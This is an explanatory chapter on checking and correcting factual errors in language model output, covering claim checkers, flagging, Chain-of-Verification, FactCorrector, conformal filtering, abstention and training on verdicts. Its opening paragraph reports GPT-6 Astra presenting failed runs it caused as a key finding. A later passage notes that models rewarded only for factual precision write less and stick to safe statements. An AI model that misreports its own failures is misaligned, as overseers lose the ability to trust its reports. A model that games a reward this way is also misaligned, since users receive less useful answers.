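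Technical failures can also look like hallucinations. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A claim checker can make the same mistake if its search service fails and it counts every empty result against the response. When the share of flagged claims suddenly jumps, a reviewer should first check the log of searches and error messages.

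### Whether the checker needs its own checker

A checker built on a language model can hallucinate too. It could report a contradiction that isn't there or misread a date. A second checker added to catch these mistakes would have the same weakness, and so would any checker added after it.

The usual reply is that judging a claim with the evidence in view is easier than recalling the fact. A model must have learned the year Marie Curie died to write it from memory, but a checker can reject 1936 by comparing it with a page that gives 1934. The checker can also be useful without being perfect. If 5% of a model's claims are false and the checker catches 80% of them, correcting those leaves 1% of claims false. To avoid needing an endless series of checkers, people compare a sample of the verdicts with the evidence and measure how often the checker is wrong.

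This reply is convincing when the evidence is clear and the checker uses it. It is much weaker when the evidence is missing, ambiguous, or hard to interpret without expert knowledge. HalluHard's judge could open full texts but still disagreed with human labels on about 12% of claims about research.

A checker can also miss a false claim because it shares the model's error. Two models trained on much of the same text may have learned the same misconception, and a checker that relies on its memory will then accept the false claim. Giving the checker evidence doesn't help if the evidence contains the same misconception. Using a different developer's model as the checker reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since developers train on many of the same websites.

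A checker that shares the model's misconceptions can look better in tests than it is in use. Suppose a model makes 50 false claims, 20 of them based on misconceptions the checker shares. If the checker catches 27 of the other 30 but only two of the shared ones, its catch rate is 58%. A test with planted errors might put the rate at 90%, because changing a date at random rarely produces a popular misconception. The test set should therefore include false claims that the model made with confidence, and people should label them from original records instead of asking another model.

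To test whether a checker relies on its memory, reviewers can give it a passage altered to say that Curie was born in Kraków, then ask whether the passage supports the claim that she was born there. A checker that uses only the passage will answer yes. A checker that answers no because it has learned that she was born in Warsaw may also accept a false claim that matches its memory, even when the evidence contradicts it.

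## Acting on the verdicts

Once a checker has contradicted the claim that Marie Curie died in 1936, the system can show the reader a warning, send the claim to an editor, correct it, delete it or withhold the whole response. Developers can also use many such verdicts to train the model. A false alarm wastes a minute or two of an editor's time, but automatic deletion would remove a true claim, and automatic correction could replace it with a false one.

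### Flagging claims for readers and reviewers

A useful flag marks the claim and shows the passage that contradicts it, so the reader can compare the two. In 2023, Spatharioti and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested colored highlights based on the model's confidence with people who used a language model to research a purchase. Without highlights, participants relied too much on the model when it was wrong. The highlights helped them notice more errors and make better decisions.

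Whether highlights help depends on what they mark. In a 2023 study of 30 programmers by Vasconcelos and colleagues, highlighting the code that programmers were most likely to edit made them faster, but highlighting the tokens to which the model had given a low probability was no better than highlighting nothing.

Flags can also make unflagged claims seem more reliable than they are. Pennycook and colleagues found this "implied truth effect" with news headlines in 2020. When some false headlines had warnings, people rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate. The effect disappeared when some true headlines had a "verified" label, probably because readers no longer assumed that an unlabeled headline had passed a check. A display of model output could label claims as supported, contradicted or unchecked, though the effect may differ for chatbot answers.

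Some of the extra trust is deserved. In the earlier example, the checker flagged 135 of 1,000 claims, and 10 of the 865 unflagged claims were false. That is an error rate of about 1.2%, down from 5% before checking, but readers may wrongly treat it as zero.

Having a reviewer check only the flagged claims saves a lot of work. At two minutes per claim, reviewing 135 flagged claims takes four and a half hours, while reviewing all 1,000 claims takes 33 hours. But the reviewer has to know the subject. When George and Stuhlmüller gave academic claims to contractors without specialist knowledge, the contractors' agreement on unsupported claims was only 38%.

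### Revising from the model's own knowledge

A program can also ask the model to correct its own response. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, give the example of a request for politicians born in New York. ChatGPT's list included Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago. Their method has four steps:

1. The model drafts a response.
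2. It writes questions that could expose errors in the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers the questions. In the "factored" version, each question has its own prompt, which leaves out the draft so that the model can't copy its earlier mistake.
4. It rewrites the draft using the answers. The most thorough version first compares each answer with the draft in a separate prompt.

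The researchers tested the method on biographies by Llama 65B, a 2023 model, and scored them with the automatic version of FActScore. The figures in the last two columns are approximate because they come from multiplying the average score by the average number of facts.

| Version | FActScore | Facts per biography | Supported facts | Unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
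| Questions and answers in one prompt | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factored, with separate comparison | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The most thorough version removed about half of the unsupported facts and few of the supported ones. The results were worse for lists. On the easier of two sets of list questions, the best version cut wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut correct names from 0.59 to 0.38. That is a loss of more than a third of the correct names, which Dhuliawala and colleagues call relatively small.

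The method works because a model often answers a narrow question correctly even after getting the same fact wrong in a longer text. About 17% of the names in the original lists were right, but the model answered about 70% of the verification questions correctly. Open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions, which the model tended to answer "yes" whether or not the fact was true.

If a model has learned the wrong date for Curie's death, however, it will probably repeat that date when asked directly. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that Chain-of-Verification can confirm wrong answers in this way when it has no outside data.

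A general request to find and fix mistakes can increase hallucinations, even when the model has the source. When George and Stuhlmüller gave GPT-4 this kind of request for its summaries of scientific abstracts, the average number of detected hallucinations per summary rose from 1.55 to 2.13. When GPT-4 checked each sentence against the cited abstracts and then revised, the average fell from 1.26 to 0.69. The paper doesn't explain why the starting figures differ, so the sizes of the two changes aren't directly comparable.

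A model told that its answer is wrong can't always fix it. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) told five models whether their first answers were correct, without revealing the right answers. This raised accuracy by only 1.1 to 7.4 percentage points compared with asking the models to reflect without that feedback. In a separate test of up to five rounds of revision, the rounds after the first added almost nothing.

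### Revising from retrieved evidence

Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FactCorrector*, describe a system that gathers evidence before it edits:

1. The system splits the response into claims and collects text from a Google search for each one.
2. A model estimates how strongly each passage supports or contradicts each claim, and how the passages relate to one another.
3. The system combines these estimates into a probability for each claim. Every claim starts at 0.5. It counts as true if it ends above 0.5, false if it ends below, and unverified if it stays at exactly 0.5.
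4. A model rewrites the response. It tries to correct the false claims using the relevant passages, and it removes the unverified ones.
5. The system scores the new version and keeps it only if factual precision has risen. It repeats the process until precision reaches a target or stops improving.

The researchers tested FactCorrector on 200 answers from a set in which half the answers came from Reddit and a model wrote the other half with deliberate errors. The table shows the share of unsupported claims before and after revision, both for FactCorrector and for a prompt that let the model revise from memory.

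| Model | Before | Revised from memory | Revised by FactCorrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 5% | 3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 30% | 9% | 7% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 26% | 6% | 7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 28% | 16% |

The starting rates differ because each model also judged the answers. Revision from memory worked well for three of the models, perhaps because they had seen similar Reddit posts in training. On biographies, it made the responses of two of the four models less accurate.

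These error rates probably overstate how well FactCorrector works. The same checker guides the edits and scores the result, so an edit that fits the checker's mistake counts as an improvement. Removing an unverified claim also raises the measured precision, even if the claim was true.

A small human evaluation of 30 answers found more damage. FactCorrector fixed 67.4% of the wrong claims but lost 27.7% of the correct ones. The answers averaged 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 correct ones, so on average a revision fixed about 1.6 errors and lost about 1.2 correct claims.

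Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also gave the system 100 true claims, which it should have left alone, along with both supporting and conflicting evidence. A separate model judged that the meaning stayed the same for 87% of the claims with Mixtral, 78% with Granite and 60% with Llama. On history answers that were already about 89% accurate or better, FactCorrector made almost no difference, and several rival methods introduced more errors than they fixed. As models improve, automatic revision will have fewer errors to fix, while the number of correct claims it could damage won't fall.

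An editing program can also make a text better supported by evidence by changing what the text is about. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) compares two editing programs, RARR and EFEC, that received the same evidence. On answers to one set of questions, EFEC raised the support score by 12.9 points but preserved the original intent of only 16% of the drafts. RARR raised the score by 8 points and preserved the intent of 90%.

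It is therefore safer to ask for the smallest possible edit to the flagged sentence. For the Curie response, that means changing 1936 to 1934. A program can confirm that the other sentences stayed the same and then check the new sentence like any other.

### Deleting doubtful claims

Deleting a claim can't introduce a false date, but someone has to decide how doubtful a claim must be before the system removes it. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, set the cutoff so that everything left in a response is correct with a chosen probability. The method, conformal factuality, needs labeled responses and a score for each claim that reflects how likely it is to be true. Mohri and Hashimoto's best score counted how often a claim reappeared in five other responses to the same prompt.

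For each labeled response, find the highest score that any false claim received, and call it r. If the response has no false claims, r is 0. Keeping only claims that score above r would remove every false claim from that response. Then sort the r values of all n labeled responses from lowest to highest. To limit the probability of an error to α, use as the cutoff the value in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

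where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. From a new response, keep only the claims that score above the cutoff.

Suppose nine labeled responses have r values of 0, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.48, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. For an 80% chance that all the remaining claims are correct, α is 0.2 and k is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The cutoff is the eighth value, 0.70.

Suppose the eight claims about Curie score 0.95, 0.92, 0.97, 0.85, 0.96, 0.74, 0.62 and 0.55, in their original order. The filter removes the false year of death, which scored 0.55, but also the true claim that she was the first woman to teach at the Sorbonne, which scored 0.62. With α at 0.1, the cutoff would rise to 0.90 and only four claims would remain. With α at 0.05, k would be 10, but there are only nine values, so the system would have to delete every claim. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 labeled responses.

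The proof assumes that the new response comes from the same source as the labeled ones. Its r value is unknown but equally likely to have any rank among the ten values, so the probability that it is no higher than the eighth labeled value is at least 8/10. If it is no higher, the filter removes every false claim.

This argument assumes that the labeled responses and the new one are exchangeable, meaning they could swap places without changing any of the probabilities, like cards dealt from a well-shuffled deck. The assumption fails if the labeled responses are celebrity biographies and the new one is medical advice.

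The guarantee is also an average over many prompts and sets of labeled examples. If the false year of death had scored 0.80, it would have passed the filter, and the 80% guarantee allows for such failures.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method with GPT-4 on 50 prompts from each of three datasets. They labeled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in crowd workers' labels. The filter raised the share of biographies with no false claims from about 25% to 80%, but it removed about half of the claims. On general questions, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points. Removing about 10% of the steps in math solutions had a similar effect. Accuracy varied with the labeled examples, with a standard deviation of about 9 points.

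### Keeping more text, and where the guarantee fails

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) shows that a guarantee that holds on average may not hold for every subject. Filtered responses were less reliable than average on subjects that probably appeared rarely in the training text. The paper's method can adjust the cutoff so that the stated probability also holds within chosen groups of prompts, such as different areas of medicine.

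They also learned a better score by combining four existing ones. With a 90% guarantee, it kept 39% of the claims on average, compared with 24% for the original score. Another option is to weaken the guarantee when it would remove too much. For an answer about the shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee removed nearly everything, while a 63% guarantee left the answer almost intact. The system can report that percentage accurately, but a patient may not find much use for an answer with a 37% chance of containing an error.

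Deletion can also break an argument by removing a step that later steps depend on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

A stricter target can make the filter remove every claim. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) reports that its filter rejected every claim on a math dataset when the allowed error probability was 2% or lower. An empty response satisfies the guarantee because it contains no false claims. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports how many responses still contain at least one claim, and whether enough correct information remains to answer the question.

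Accuracy could fall below the target in tests that broke exchangeability. This happened when a cutoff set using claims by GPT-4 was applied to claims by the smaller Qwen3-4B, most noticeably in math. Replacing some true claims with plausible false ones had a similar effect. Adding enough false claims to the labeled examples restored the target accuracy but left many more responses empty.

Even a change of settings can invalidate the cutoff. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models and found that, after calibration, changing the randomness of their output or compressing them made the filter less reliable than its original test suggested. The cutoff should be set again after any such change.

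### Withholding the response

Sometimes it is better to reject the whole response. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) generate 20 responses to each prompt and score each response by multiplying its claim scores. The system picks at random from the responses that score above a calibrated threshold, but by design it sometimes abstains instead. If no response passes, it always abstains.

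On math problems, this gave more complete solutions than Mohri and Hashimoto's filter at strict targets. It kept full answers to easy prompts but more often gave no answer to hard ones. On biographies, the model that judged usefulness rated the versions with deleted claims higher on average when abstentions were counted. No people rated the responses, so it isn't clear which approach readers would prefer.

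Withholding answers can make a system look more accurate simply because it answers fewer questions, as the SimpleQA results showed. If a system answers only 50 of 100 questions and gets 8 wrong, an answer the user receives still has a 16% chance of being wrong.

Withholding one unsupported detail often works better than withholding the whole response. If a document gives the place of an event but not the date, Huang recommends returning only the place. Likewise, the Curie response could keep its seven supported claims and note that the year of her death needs checking.

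### Training the model on verdicts

The other options act on one response at a time, while training can reduce errors in future responses. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues did this in 2023 with a method called FactTune. A model writes several responses to the same prompt, and a checker scores each by its factual precision. Training on pairs of these responses then makes the higher-scoring one more likely. A second version scores responses using the model's own confidence instead of outside evidence. Compared with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, FactTune cut the factual error rate by 58% on biographies and 40% on medical questions.

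Rewarding factual precision alone encourages a model to write less or to stick to safe statements. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a 2025 paper from Meta, reports that responses became less detailed or less relevant when an automatic factuality score was the only reward in reinforcement learning. When the researchers also rewarded detail and relevance, the hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six benchmarks, while the level of detail rose by 23% and overall helpfulness didn't fall.

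*Beyond Binary Rewards*, a 2026 conference paper by Damani and colleagues, instead has the model state its confidence along with its answer and lowers the reward when that confidence doesn't match the result. This reward discourages confident guessing, but it applies to whole answers, so it doesn't teach the model which claim in a long response is wrong.

Verdicts can also be used to train a separate editor. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues trained a small model on FactCorrector's corrections to revise a response in one step, without searching. The small model improved precision less than the full system with all four judge models did, and its gains were smaller on new kinds of questions.

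Training on a checker's verdicts passes the checker's mistakes on to the model. If the checker often rejects true but obscure claims, the model learns to avoid them, and if the checker accepts a popular misconception, training does not discourage the model from repeating it. Developers should therefore test the trained model with a different checker and some human labels, and measure length, detail and relevance as well as accuracy.

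### Checking everything or checking by risk

Checking every claim takes time and money. FactCorrector compares every claim with every passage it retrieves, so a response with eight claims and three different passages retrieved for each needs 8 × 24 = 192 comparisons. SAFE, the web-search checker from 2024, cost $0.19 per response. Running many of these steps in parallel can reduce the delay, but not the computation.

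A checker that needs less computation can help. Chen and colleagues found that small entailment models roughly matched or outperformed much larger language models at scoring claims. They report that the small models use less than a hundredth of the computation, but their own estimates for equal amounts of text imply about a thirtieth in one of the main comparisons.

Risk-based checking saves more by skipping some responses, but it misses more errors. Suppose a full check costs $0.19 per response and catches 80% of the responses that contain an error. A risk score that costs almost nothing selects 30% of responses for checking, including 70% of those with errors. The average cost per response falls to about $0.06, but the share of faulty responses caught falls from 80% to 56% (0.7 × 0.8).

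The same kind of arithmetic applies to a single claim. Ignoring the cost of false alarms, a check is worthwhile if

probability of an error × catch rate × cost of the error > cost of the check

A checker that costs 2 cents per claim and catches 80% of errors pays for itself on a claim with a 1% chance of being wrong if an error would cost more than $2.50. An error in a drug dose would easily cost more than that.

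Checking also delays the answer. A chatbot can show a low-risk answer at once and add flags when the check finishes, but an automatic message about a drug dose should wait for the check. In one general test, Haque and colleagues skipped the search for 20% of the questions by accepting answers that the model itself rated highly, at the risk of missing wrong answers that it also rated highly.

Their experiment also shows why a system needs a plan for checks that don't finish. The search service reached its usage limit during a test of 150 questions about who held a role at a given time, and 64 of them produced no result. In ordinary use, the system should mark such claims as unchecked and hold back the ones that could do serious harm until the search works again.
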